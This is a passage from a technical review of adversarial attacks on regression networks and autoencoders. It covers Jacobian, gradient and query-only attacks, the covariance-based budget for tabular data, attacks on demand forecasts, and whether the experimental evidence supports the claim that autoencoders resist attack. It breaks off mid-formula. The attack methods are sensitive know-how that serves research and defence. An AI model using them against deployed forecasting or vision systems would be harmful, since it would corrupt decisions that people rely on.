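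The choice of norm matters here. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, the worst perturbation moves the output of either network by 0.01. Noise of the same length moves the smaller network's output by about 0.001 and the larger one's by about 0.0001. The attacker's advantage over noise still grows with network size, from about tenfold to about a hundredfold, but the attack does no more damage to the larger network.

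The argument also assumes that the sensitivity is spread over many inputs. If one weight is 1 and the rest are zero, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves the output by 0.01 however many inputs there are. Experiments are needed to show how trained networks behave, and the largest recent one used classifiers. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 classifiers on pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated images. They scaled the same pictures to four sizes, which changed the number of inputs but not the content.

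For each image size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the most robust classifier and measured the mean squared change per pixel at which 90% of attacks succeeded. Between images of 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 for the food pictures and more than 20 for the AI-generated ones. But the number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation increased by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7, depending on the data. Attackers can use fainter changes on larger images, which is what matters if a person is looking, but the larger images were harder to attack when measured by total length. The researchers leave open whether the effect comes from high-dimensional geometry, the images or the design of the networks. They did not test regression networks, so the study is only indirect evidence about those.

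### A Jacobian attack for tables of data

In *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (2021), Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues adapted the Jacobian method to tabular data, such as a flight's distance, speed and departure delay. They made the same two approximations as Balda and colleagues, but changed the perturbation budget, the measure of output error and the choice of sign.

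Their budget is

‖Σ^(−1/2) η‖ ≤ δ,

where Σ is typically the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. If Σ contains only the variances, the formula measures each change in standard deviations of that input. If it also contains the correlations, unusual combinations cost more. Suppose two inputs have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 costs 0.103 under an ℓ2 budget, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 costs 0.447. This is a sensible feature for tables, where a row with an implausible combination of values might attract attention.

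The covariance doesn't make the problem harder. After a change of variables, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the matrix A = JΣ^(1/2) under an ordinary budget, then multiplies it by δΣ^(1/2) to return to the original units. Gupta and colleagues list six combinations of input and output norms that have explicit solutions.

| Budget on the input | Measure of the output change | Best perturbation, before converting back |
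|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | The direction that A stretches most |
| ℓ2 | Largest single change | Along the longest row of A |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | The signs of the row with the largest sum of absolute entries |
| ℓ1 | Sum of absolute changes | One input, whose column has the largest sum of absolute entries |
| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | One input, whose column is longest |
| ℓ1 | Largest single change | One input, whose column contains the largest absolute entry |

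Finding the best perturbation is NP-hard when an ℓ∞ budget is combined with an ℓ2 output measure. The problem becomes easy if the attacker cares only about the largest change in any single output, because each row of the Jacobian A can then be treated separately. It is also easy for a network with a single output, because the Jacobian then has only one row, the gradient of the output, and the best signs for the perturbation are the signs of that gradient's entries. Following this gradient instead of the gradient of the loss also avoids the zero-gradient problem.

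Under the linear approximation, η and −η move the output equally far, so Gupta and colleagues run the real network on each and keep the one whose output is further from the correct value y, or from the original output if y is unknown. Suppose the correct value is 9, the network predicts 10, and the attack can move the prediction by 2 either way. Moving it to 12 gives an error of 3, while moving it to 8 gives an error of 1. For ℓ2 attacks, they also tried refining the result with a projected gradient method, but this improved it only marginally.

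### Attacks on one pixel or a few inputs

When an attacker controls only some of the inputs, Gupta and colleagues use a mask to remove the others before computing the perturbation. Computing the full attack and then deleting the forbidden changes gives a weaker attack. In the two-input example, the full ℓ2 attack is (0.071, 0.071), and deleting the second change leaves one that moves the output by 0.158. An attack computed for the first input alone uses the whole budget and moves the output by 0.224. The mask also lets the attacker exclude categorical inputs such as the airline, which cannot change by a fraction.

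In other attacks, the attacker can change only a limited number of inputs but chooses which ones. For a grey image, the ℓ1 solution is already a single-pixel attack. A pixel in a colour image has three numbers, so Balda and colleagues divide the inputs into groups and allow changes in only one group, which they call a single-subset attack.

With the gradient method, the attacker adds up the absolute gradient entries in each group, picks the group with the largest sum and changes each of its members by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. Suppose one pixel has the gradient entries 3, −1 and 1, and another has 2, 2 and −2. The sums are 5 and 6, so the attacker changes the second pixel, although the first has the largest single entry. With the Jacobian method, the attacker finds the best signs within each group and then compares the groups. This is simple for colour pixels,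 because three numbers have only four different sign patterns, up to flipping all three signs. To attack several pixels, the attacker repeats the gradient method, excluding pixels that have already been changed.

The same idea applies to forecasts. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes an attack on electricity-demand forecasts that changes only the inputs with the largest gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, study large pretrained forecasting networks and limit both the fraction of time steps that may change and the size of each change. Searching for the best time steps takes a lot of computation, so by default they change the most recent ones, which they found to be the most vulnerable.

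The limit on the size of the perturbations is a constant times the variance of the input series. Variance has squared units, so a change of units that makes the values ten times as large makes the limit a hundred times as large. The attack becomes ten times as strong relative to the data, unless the series are first brought to a common scale. A limit based on the standard deviation would not have this problem.

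### Targeted and universal perturbations

The forecasting study by Zhang and colleagues covers targeted and untargeted attacks with one formula:

maximise σ · L(f(x+η), y),

where L is a loss such as the squared error. With σ = +1 the attacker drives the forecast away from y, and with σ = −1 towards it. For the untargeted attack, y is the network's original forecast, so a gradient attack on the squared error that starts at η = 0 runs into the zero-gradient trap. A targeted attack doesn't, because its target differs from the current output.

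The targets in that study are altered versions of the original forecast. The attacker may scale it up or down, flip it, add a steady upward or downward drift, or shift it at selected times. A gradual drift may be harder to notice than a wild error and could still lead to bad decisions.

When a network has only one output, the attacker can simply try to push it up or down. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, attack electricity demand forecasts this way by changing the temperatures that the network receives. Their white-box attack follows the gradient of the forecast itself, with a penalty that grows without limit as the perturbation approaches the budget.

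The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target. In the linear approximation, the attacker has to solve Jη = d, where d is the desired change in the output. In the two-input example, changing the output by (0.2, 0) requires the perturbation (0.05, 0.05), which has an ℓ2 length of 0.071. An equally large change of (0, 0.2) requires (0.1, −0.1), which is twice as long. Small perturbations may be unable to reach some targets. If an autoencoder compresses 784 pixels into 20 numbers, small perturbations can move its output in at most 20 independent directions, and the change needed to reach most other images is not a combination of these. Larger perturbations may still reach such a target, since the linear approximation no longer holds for them.

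For classifiers, a targeted attack seems to need a moderately larger perturbation than an untargeted one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that reaching a chosen label took on average between 2.2 and 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack, which makes the perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as long. These ratios can't be carried over to autoencoders, because an attack on a classifier only has to move the input into the chosen label's region, while a regression target may specify particular values for hundreds of outputs.

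A universal perturbation is a single η that damages the output for many inputs, so the attacker can compute it once and add it to every camera frame. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey from 2017, shows one such pattern causing a classifier to mislabel several photographs. For regression, the Jacobian method extends directly to universal perturbations. To maximise the average squared shift in the output under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker averages JᵀJ over the inputs and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

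Whether this works depends on how similar the Jacobians are. Suppose half the inputs have the Jacobian [[2, 2], [1, −1]] from the example and the other half have [[2, −2], [1, 1]]. The worst direction is (1, 1) for the first half and (1, −1) for the second, with a gain of 2.83 in both cases. But the average of JᵀJ is 5 times the identity matrix, so every direction has the same root-mean-square gain, 2.24. A universal perturbation is then no more effective than random noise of the same size, although a perturbation chosen separately for each input would be.

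### Attacks that use only queries

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient from the network's weights, but can estimate it from queries. The simplest way is to move one input up and down by a small amount h and see how the output changes:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for input i and 0 for all others. Chen and colleagues use two-sided differences of this kind against demand forecasts, and point out that some companies sell forecasting as a service that customers can query. They also describe an alternative, in which the attacker trains a substitute network on similar data and computes the perturbation on that.

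The number of queries grows with the number of inputs. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports two queries per input for each step of ZOO, an early attack of this type on classifiers that runs for hundreds to thousands of steps. At that rate, attacking a forecast based on 24 hourly temperatures would take 48 queries per step, and attacking a colour photograph with 150,000 inputs would take 300,000. *Prior Convictions* (2018) calls the number of queries needed by the basic method prohibitive for this reason.

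The Jacobian J is easier to estimate from queries for a regression network than for a classifier that returns only a label, since a tiny change to the input usually leaves the label the same. A regression network returns all its outputs each time, so one pair of queries gives an estimate of a whole column of J. For an MNIST autoencoder, 1,568 queries are enough to estimate the complete Jacobian at one image, and the attacker can then use any of the Jacobian solutions without knowing the network's weights.

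A small h makes the linear approximation more accurate but increases the effect of rounding and noise. If a steering network reports angles to the nearest tenth of a degree, an input change that moves the angle by 0.005 degrees will usually appear to have no effect. A variational autoencoder that draws its code at random also adds noise, so the attacker would have to average over repeated queries.

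The zero-gradient problem also arises when the attacker estimates gradients by finite differences. If the loss is the squared shift from f(x), two-sided differences at η = 0 cancel to first order, just as the true gradient is zero there. One-sided differences are positive for every input that affects the output, whichever way that input should move, so they show which columns of J are long but not the sign of the change each input needs. Starting from a random nearby point solves this problem as well.

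To save queries, the attacker can change all the inputs at once in a random direction u. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the usual estimate as

( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ · u,

where f stands for the single number that the attacker wants to change and μ is a small step size. This takes only two queries, and the average over many random directions approaches the true gradient. A single estimate is poor, because it always points along u or directly against it. With 784 inputs, the cosine of its angle to the true gradient is typically about 1/28, so the attacker has to take many steps or average many estimates.

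SimBA, which Zhang and colleagues also apply to forecasts, does not use gradients. The attacker picks a direction from a fixed list, takes a small step in that direction, and keeps the step if the objective improves. Otherwise the attacker tries the opposite step, and moves on to another direction if that fails too. The list may consist of single time steps, slow waves or short wavelets. Perturbing a single time step leaves a spike, whereas adding a slow wave spreads the change over the whole series.

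## The experiments that set autoencoders apart

The belief that autoencoders resist attack rests largely on experiments from 2016, in which Tabacof and colleagues tried to make an autoencoder reconstruct a different image from the one it received. They knew of no earlier attack aimed at autoencoders. In 2018, two of them and a third colleague repeated the test on more networks, and Balda and colleagues ran the untargeted attacks described above on two autoencoders and a colourisation network.

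### Matching the latent code of another image

Suppose the attacker starts with a handwritten 3 and chooses a 7 as the target. The attack succeeds if the altered input still looks like the 3 but the output looks like the 7.

Tabacof and colleagues first tried the obvious method, minimising the distance between the output and the target image, but it only blurred the reconstruction. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that a grey compromise between the original and the target already removes most of the pixel-by-pixel error. If a pixel is 0 in the original and 1 in the target, an output of 0.5 removes three quarters of the squared error.

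They then attacked the latent code instead. The code is the decoder's only input, so if the altered 3 has the same code as the 7, the decoder outputs its reconstruction of the 7. The attacker solves

minimise Δ(zₐ, zₜ) + C · ‖η‖, with every pixel of x + η in the valid range,

where zₐ = e(x + η) is the code of the altered image, zₜ is the code of the target, Δ measures how far apart the two codes are, and C is a constant that sets the price of distorting the input. With 20 latent numbers, as in their MNIST networks, the attacker has to match 20 values instead of 784 pixels, and the search doesn't involve the decoder at all.

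For plain autoencoders, Δ was the ℓ2 distance. The encoder of a VAE outputs a distribution, and there Tabacof and colleagues found that the KL divergence worked better and was easier to justify. If the two images have the same standard deviation σ for some latent number, that number contributes

(μₐ − μₜ)² / (2σ²)

to the divergence, where μₐ and μₜ are the two means. A gap of 0.5 between the means contributes 12.5 if σ is 0.1 but only 0.125 if σ is 1. The attack therefore concentrates on the latent numbers that the encoder determines precisely, and mostly ignores those that are nearly pure noise.

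This formulation sets no fixed limit on the distortion. A large C keeps the distortion tiny, and a small C lets the attacker distort the input by almost any amount to match the code. Tabacof and colleagues considered restricting each pixel to an imperceptible change, as others did for classifiers, but decided against it because the reconstructions then looked too unlike the target. Instead, they ran every attack with 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) to 2²⁰ (about a million), and looked at the whole range of results.

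Many later studies give the attacker an easier task. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) describes untargeted output and latent attacks, which use a limited change to the input to push the output or the latent code as far as possible from its original value. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses an untargeted latent attack against detectors that contain an autoencoder.

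### A near-linear trade-off

Tabacof and colleagues trained a VAE and a plain autoencoder on each of two data sets, MNIST and SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers. The MNIST networks were fully connected, and the SVHN networks were convolutional, with 100 latent numbers. For each network, they drew 25 random pairs of an original and a target image and ran 100 attacks per pair, or 2,500 in total. A VAE's output is partly random, so they averaged 100 reconstructions for each attack on a VAE.

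They plotted two quantities for each attack. The distortion is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by the distance between the original and the target. The remaining distance is the distance between the output and the target, rescaled so that the network's reconstruction of the target scores 0 and its reconstruction of the original scores 1. Suppose the original and the target are 10 apart, the reconstruction of the target is 3 from the target, and the reconstruction of the original is 9.5 from the target. An attack with a perturbation of length 4 and an output 6.25 from the target then has a distortion of 4 / 10 = 0.4 and a remaining distance of (6.25 − 3) / (9.5 − 3) = 0.5.

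Perturbations of the size that fools classifiers left the reconstructions almost untouched. Producing an output very close to the target required heavy distortion of the input. Tabacof and colleagues chose C by hand and found some cases between these extremes, in which the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target. As distortion increased, the remaining distance to the target fell almost in a straight line, without the sudden drop they had hoped for, so each gain for the attacker required a proportional increase in distortion. The line flattened once the altered image had practically the same code as the target. They used the distortion at this bend to measure resistance. By that measure, the VAEs were slightly more resistant than the plain autoencoders, and MNIST was much harder to attack than SVHN.

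Tabacof and colleagues explain the difference between the data sets by saying that large, complex models tend to be easier to attack. Their experiment can't test this, because the SVHN networks differed from the MNIST networks in images, layers and code size.

A network that copies its input is again a helpful baseline. To make it output the target, an attacker has to turn the original into the target completely, which is a distortion of 1. Changing the input halfway changes the output halfway, so the trade-off is a straight line. In the experiments, the measured trade-off curve flattened well before a distortion of 1, so the attacker did better than by replacing the image. These autoencoders were therefore less resistant to this attack than the copying network, and they looked robust only in comparison with classifiers.

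### Why a classifier's label flips suddenly

For that comparison, Tabacof and colleagues attacked classifiers on the same two data sets. They paired each original image with a wrong class, varied C as before, and recorded the probabilities the classifier gave to the original and wrong classes. These probabilities barely changed at first, then swapped over a narrow range of distortion.

To find out whether the jump came from the network or from the probability scale, Tabacof and colleagues converted each probability p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). The logits changed in proportion to the distortion, much as the autoencoders' outputs had. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In their view, this step hides the underlying linear behaviour.

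To illustrate the effect, suppose that in a two-class classifier, the logit of the wrong class starts at −10 and rises by 2 with each unit of distortion.

| Distortion | Logit of the wrong class | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Between distortions of 4 and 6 the probability rises by 0.76, although the logit has moved by only a fifth of its total range.

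Tabacof and colleagues took the result as support for Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. They argued that the softmax increases the vulnerability by turning proportional changes in the logits into much larger changes in probability. This amplification explains the shape of the curve and the high confidence of many wrong labels, but it doesn't fully explain the attacker's success, because the softmax never changes which class has the highest score. In the example, the label would flip at a distortion of 5 with or without the softmax.

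The attacker's advantage comes from how attacks are scored. At a distortion of 5.1, the classifier's label is wrong and the attack counts as a complete success. An autoencoder whose output has moved 51% of the way to the target produces something between a 3 and a 7, which counts as a partial failure. If both networks respond linearly, as these experiments suggest, the difference in apparent robustness may be due more to what the attacker has to achieve than to the networks. Tabacof and colleagues give no figure for how much harder the autoencoders were to attack, and one can't be derived from their two kinds of plot because they have no common scale. Within about a year, the survey *Adversarial Examples* nevertheless repeated the finding that autoencoders are much harder to attack.

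### The 2018 follow-up

Tabacof and colleagues had judged their plots by eye. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, instead computed the area under the curve of remaining distance against distortion and multiplied it by 100. A score near 100 means that the attack brought the output almost no closer to the target, and a low score means that a little distortion brought it close.

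*Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017), which describes the 2016 experiments as concurrent work, had already offered an alternative measure of success, an extra classifier that takes the latent code as its input. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that this method requires labelled data and tests only whether the reconstruction belongs to the target's class, so a 7 that looks different from the target 7 would count as a success. They were concerned with something closer to forgery, and imagine a sender who compresses an innocent-looking contract with an autoencoder and a recipient whose decoder produces a contract with different terms.

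They tested three kinds of VAE on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, a set of face photographs. One VAE was fully connected, one was convolutional, and the third was DRAW, which builds up the image over several steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one patch at a time. They ran DRAW with 1 or 16 steps, with and without attention. They also varied the size of the latent code and attacked both the code and the output. This made 72 combinations, each with 20 image pairs and 51 values of C, for a total of 73,440 points. Each point was the average of 128 attempts.

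The table gives the average scores over the three data sets.

| Network | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, with attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that DRAW is much more resistant than the other networks, and that both its repeated steps and its attention mechanism contribute. The evidence for attention is good, since adding it raised the score against both attacks. The evidence for repeated steps depends on the attack. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score against the latent attack from 19 to 75 out of 100, but the score against the output attack stayed about the same (27 and 26). With attention, the 16-step network scored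 95 against the latent attack but 47 against the output attack, so testing only the latent attack would have overstated its resistance.

In 2016 the output attack had only blurred the picture, but now it was about as effective as the latent attack against the fully connected VAE. This shows that not all autoencoders resist the output attack.

A copying network would score 50, because its curve is a straight line from 1 down to 0. Every network in the table averaged below that against the stronger of the two attacks. DRAW with 16 steps and attention scored above 50 only on MNIST, where it scored 69 against the output attack, compared with 34 on SVHN and 40 on CelebA.

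An attack with a low score can still be visible. A score of 25, for example, can come from a straight line that reaches the target at half the distance between the two images, and a change of that size is easy to see. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report that no attack reproduced the target well without immediately visible distortion of the input, and they call attacking autoencoders "a hard task". Their findings apply to attacks that try to produce a particular image. They ran no untargeted attacks, and only suggest that readers can judge untargeted resistance to some extent by comparing the reconstructions before and after an attack.

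They also write that CelebA was the hardest data set to attack and SVHN the easiest. SVHN does have the lowest of their averages over all attacks, at 31, but MNIST's average (47) is higher than CelebA's (40). CelebA scores highest only for the latent attack, where it leads by just two points.

### Balda and colleagues' autoencoders and colourisation network

Balda and colleagues dropped the target image and tried to make the output as wrong as possible. They trained one fully connected autoencoder on MNIST, which compressed its input by 96%, to about 31 numbers, and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, which compressed its input by 50%. Their third network coloured grey versions of photographs from the STL-10 collection. For each network, they averaged the output PSNR over 20 randomly chosen images and compared every attack with random noise of the same kind and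 size.

The MNIST autoencoder removed random noise from a digit but not an adversarial perturbation. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood attacks on a single pixel, but attacks on 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, degraded its output significantly more than random changes to the same number of pixels. Balda and colleagues count the digit and 100-pixel tests in favour of autoencoders. In both tests, however, the attack clearly did more damage than random changes, so they are better evidence that autoencoders are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations than that they are robust.

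The colourisation network did worse, producing badly wrong colours from altered inputs that looked nearly identical to the originals. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time lowered the output PSNR by over 10 dB more than a single step did, which means more than ten times the mean squared error. Repeated steps also strengthened the attack on the MNIST autoencoder, but less. Testing with only the one-step attack would have greatly understated how vulnerable the colourisation network was.

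Balda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are "somehow robust to adversarial noise", but that this may not hold for networks in other regression problems. Part of this contrast may come from the measurements. Balda's 2019 dissertation contains the same experiments, and its graphs use a scale of 12 to 22 dB for the output of the MNIST autoencoder and 15 to 40 dB for that of the colourisation network. The autoencoder apparently reached only about 22 dB even with a very small perturbation, because compressing a digit so heavily already causes a sizeable error.

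PSNR is logarithmic, so the same added error lowers it less when a network's output is already poor. If an attack adds 0.001 to the mean squared error, a network that starts at 22 dB loses only 0.6 dB, while one that starts at 40 dB loses more than 10 dB. The colourisation network may still be more vulnerable, but we can't tell by how much from the drop in PSNR alone.

Balda added a test of YOLO, a network that finds objects in photographs and outputs the position and size of a box around each one. Adversarial perturbations severely degraded its results. The loss he measured combines errors in the boxes with errors in the objects' labels, so the test doesn't isolate regression. At the end of the chapter he writes that regression problems turned out to be "equally vulnerable", which fits poorly with his remark shortly before that autoencoders are somehow robust.

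### What one colourisation network and 20 images can establish

Twenty images are enough to detect a large average effect. If the PSNR varied between images with a standard deviation of 3 dB, the average over 20 of them would have a standard error of about 0.7 dB. A gap of 10 dB would then be far outside chance, but a difference of 1 dB between two attacks could easily be due to chance. Twenty images are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. If an attack ruined one image in ten, a sample of 20 would include none of the ruined images about 12% of the time.

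The greater limitation is that only one colourisation network was tested. The result proves that such a network can be highly sensitive, but not that colourisation is a riskier task than autoencoding. The network also differed from the two autoencoders in design, training images and input size, any of which could have caused the difference in sensitivity.

In *Deep Image Destruction* (2021), Choi, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 16 networks and five tasks: colourisation, deblurring, denoising, enlarging images, and translating one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras. They tested a different colourisation network on 1,000 photographs. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They divided the PSNR of the altered input by the PSNR of the altered output, measuring each against its unattacked version. A network that copied its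 input would score 1, and a vulnerable network would score higher.

Random noise gave scores near 1. A 50-step gradient attack gave clearly higher scores for every task except denoising, so the weakness of colourisation isn't specific to the network that Balda and colleagues chose. The score is only a rough guide, because it divides one logarithm by another. A fall from 40 dB at the input to 30 dB at the output gives 1.33, and a fall from 20 to 10 dB gives 2, although the squared error grows tenfold in both cases.

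Networks with the same structure also differed in vulnerability. Choi and colleagues compared two image-enlarging networks with the same design but different training losses, and the one trained to produce sharp, realistic textures was more vulnerable. The translation networks shared both design and training method, yet the one that turned apples into oranges was the least vulnerable and the one that turned horses into zebras was the most. Results from a single network therefore can't be generalized to its task, let alone to all regression outside autoencoding.

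The three denoising networks resisted the attacks. Choi and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the networks learned to remove whatever didn't belong to the original picture. The other networks had to infer missing colour or detail from faint cues in the input, and they amplified the perturbation in the process. None of the 16 networks was trained to reproduce its input, so the study doesn't show how a plain autoencoder compares with them.

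## The argument that autoencoders resist attack, premise by premise

People who call autoencoders robust may mean that an attacker has trouble spoiling an autoencoder's reconstructions, as Tabacof and colleagues concluded in 2016, or that an autoencoder placed in front of a classifier protects the classifier. Evidence for one claim is only weak evidence for the other, since a classifier can still correctly label a badly wrong reconstruction.

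### Who believed it, and how firmly

The claim about reconstructions comes mainly from one group at the University of Campinas in Brazil, which stated it firmly in 2016. A survey repeated it within about a year. In 2018 Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues still found autoencoders hard to attack, but they called the literature on such attacks "extremely scarce" and left open what makes a network resistant. Balda and colleagues called autoencoders only "somehow robust" that year. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that researchers long thought autoencoders robust.

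Sun, Chen and Huang (2020) took the opposite view in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, writing that current autoencoders "are easily attacked". They took both their attack and their robustness score from the 2018 paper. In their opening example, DRAW, the network that had come out as the most resistant, reconstructs a slightly altered 1 as a 0. One example can't overturn an average over many image pairs, so the two papers disagree more in their wording than in their evidence. Three years later, the survey *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) listed autoencoders for compression and noise removal as vulnerable and described defences for them as not well researched. The belief that autoencoders resist attack therefore lasted about four years among the few people who had studied the question.

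The claim about protecting classifiers had more supporters. Folz, Palacio and colleagues, in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, built a defence around the autoencoder's bottleneck, the narrow layer that holds the latent code. *A Generative Model based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier* (2020) concluded that an autoencoder between the data and the model can give "considerable defense and robustness". In that study, plain autoencoders protected best and VAEs worst. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, made the strongest claim, describing the robustness as inherent to autoencoders.

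### The steps of the argument

None of these papers sets out the whole case for robust reconstructions, but it can be pieced together from them:

1. Perturbations large enough to fool a classifier hardly change an autoencoder's output.
2. Some property of autoencoders explains this.
3. Autoencoders in general therefore resist attack.

The observation in the first step is sound for the attacks it was based on, which were designed to make small networks output a specific different image. It is much less certain for untargeted attacks, which clearly damaged an MNIST autoencoder's output more than random noise did.

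The argument depends mostly on its explanation of why autoencoders resist attack. Results from a few networks can support a conclusion about all autoencoders only if those networks share a property that causes the resistance. All autoencoders must have this property, and networks that proved easy to attack, such as those for colourisation, must lack it. The property must also limit the worst-case gain, because making the average perturbation harmless does not protect against an attacker who chooses the perturbation's direction.

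### The missing softmax

Tabacof and colleagues blamed part of the weakness of classifiers on the softmax, which autoencoders lack. But networks for colourisation, steering and demand forecasting usually have no softmax on their outputs either. Its absence may distinguish regression from classification, but it can't explain why autoencoders should be safer than other regression networks.

Tabacof and colleagues also found that an autoencoder's output changes roughly in proportion to the distortion of its input. This rules out a sudden jump, but the harm depends on how steep the response is. If one network's output moves as far as its input and another's moves 20 times as far, both respond proportionally, but a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the first output by 0.1 and the second by 2. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed near-linear behaviour for networks' vulnerability to attack, so it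 is odd to treat it as evidence of robustness.

### Training to copy the input

A better reason to expect robustness is that an autoencoder's correct output is its input, so a network that does this task well never has to amplify a change in the input.

For a linear autoencoder this can be made exact. Principal components are the perpendicular directions in which the training data vary most. With k latent numbers, the linear autoencoder with the smallest squared error projects the input onto the first k of them:

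f(x) = m + UUᵀ(x − m),

where m is the average training input and the columns of U are the k directions, each of length 1. The Jacobian is UUᵀ. Any perturbation η splits into a part inside the subspace that these directions span and a part perpendicular to it. The projection keeps the inside part unchanged and deletes the rest. By Pythagoras the inside part can't be longer than η, and it is exactly as long when η lies wholly in the subspace. The worst-case gain under an ℓ2 budget is therefore exactly 1, for every input and every budget.

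By contrast, a network that has to undo a measurement may have to amplify errors. Suppose a sensor records Ax, and the matrix A has a singular value of 0.01, so one feature of x reaches the sensor at a hundredth of its strength. To recover x, the network has to multiply that feature by 100. Its worst-case gain is then at least 100, and an error of 0.01 in the measurement can become an error of 1 in the output. Training can't remove this sensitivity without making the network recover the feature inaccurately.

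So the tasks do differ, but this doesn't guarantee that a trained non-linear autoencoder has a low gain, because the training loss measures only how well the training images are reconstructed, not how the output changes around them.

Accurate reconstruction would make an autoencoder robust if it extended to the attacked images. If a network reconstructs both x and x + η to within a distance r, its output shifts by at most ‖η‖ + 2r, by the triangle inequality. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' results suggested that autoencoders with better reconstructions were harder to attack. But an attacker looks for images close to x that the network reconstructs badly, and these need not resemble anything in the training data.

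The training data may not determine how sensitive an autoencoder is to some of its inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs, and the second is 0 in every training example. The function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 50x₂, 0) then reconstructs all the training data perfectly, yet changing the second input by 0.1 moves the output by 5. (This function is linear, so the guarantee above applies to projection onto principal components, not to linear functions in general.) MNIST has such inputs, because the corner pixels of its images are always black. If a pixel is 0 in every training example, the weights attached to it receive no gradient, so they keep their random starting values unless a weight penalty shrinks them.

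A non-linear network can also be steep in directions where the data do vary. For example, an autoencoder might memorise two images at a distance of 10 from each other and output whichever is nearer to its input. It makes no error on either image, and an attacker starting from either one needs a perturbation longer than 5 to change the output. Close to the midpoint, however, a perturbation of 0.01 can switch the output from one image to the other, a gain of 1,000. This autoencoder behaves like a classifier, although its loss is an ordinary reconstruction error.

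Real autoencoders seem to lie between the projection and this extreme. In the 2018 experiments, the simplest VAE's scores correspond roughly to reaching the target with a perturbation half as long as the distance between the two images, which suggests a gain of about 2 along that path. This gain is modest but larger than the projection allows, and an attacker with no fixed target can search for steeper paths.

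### The bottleneck as a noise filter

The bottleneck is perhaps the most intuitive explanation. An autoencoder that compresses 784 pixels into 32 numbers must discard most of the information in its input, and one might expect it to discard a small perturbation too.

The premise holds for random noise. A random perturbation of 784 inputs spreads evenly over all directions, so projecting it onto 32 dimensions keeps on average 32/784 of its squared length, or about √(32/784) = 0.20 of its length. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies inside the subspace, and the projection leaves it unchanged. It then moves the output about five times as far as random noise of the same length.

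| Latent numbers | Share of random noise that passes | Share of the worst perturbation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 392 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 784 | 1 | 1 |

Narrowing a linear autoencoder's bottleneck improves its results in a noise test without lowering its worst-case gain. The MNIST autoencoder that Balda and colleagues attacked had about 31 latent numbers, and it removed random noise but not the adversarial perturbation. This is a good reason not to infer robustness from noise tests, but it doesn't by itself show that the autoencoder amplified anything, because a projection with no amplification would show the same pattern.

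*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* makes nearly the reverse argument, that compression leaves the network ill-conditioned and that ill-conditioned networks can amplify small perturbations. A matrix is ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is many times its smallest, and the paper counts this ratio as infinite when the matrix deletes some directions completely. The projection's singular values are all 1 or 0, so by this definition it is as ill-conditioned as a matrix can be, yet its gain is only 1. A network amplifies perturbations when it has a large singular value. Compression guarantees only that some singular values are small, which means that changes in those directions have little effect on the output. The width of the bottleneck doesn't determine whether training also produces large ones.

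### Contractive and denoising training

Some autoencoders do learn under a pressure that bears on the gain. The contractive autoencoder adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, in essence

λ · ‖∂z/∂x‖²_F,

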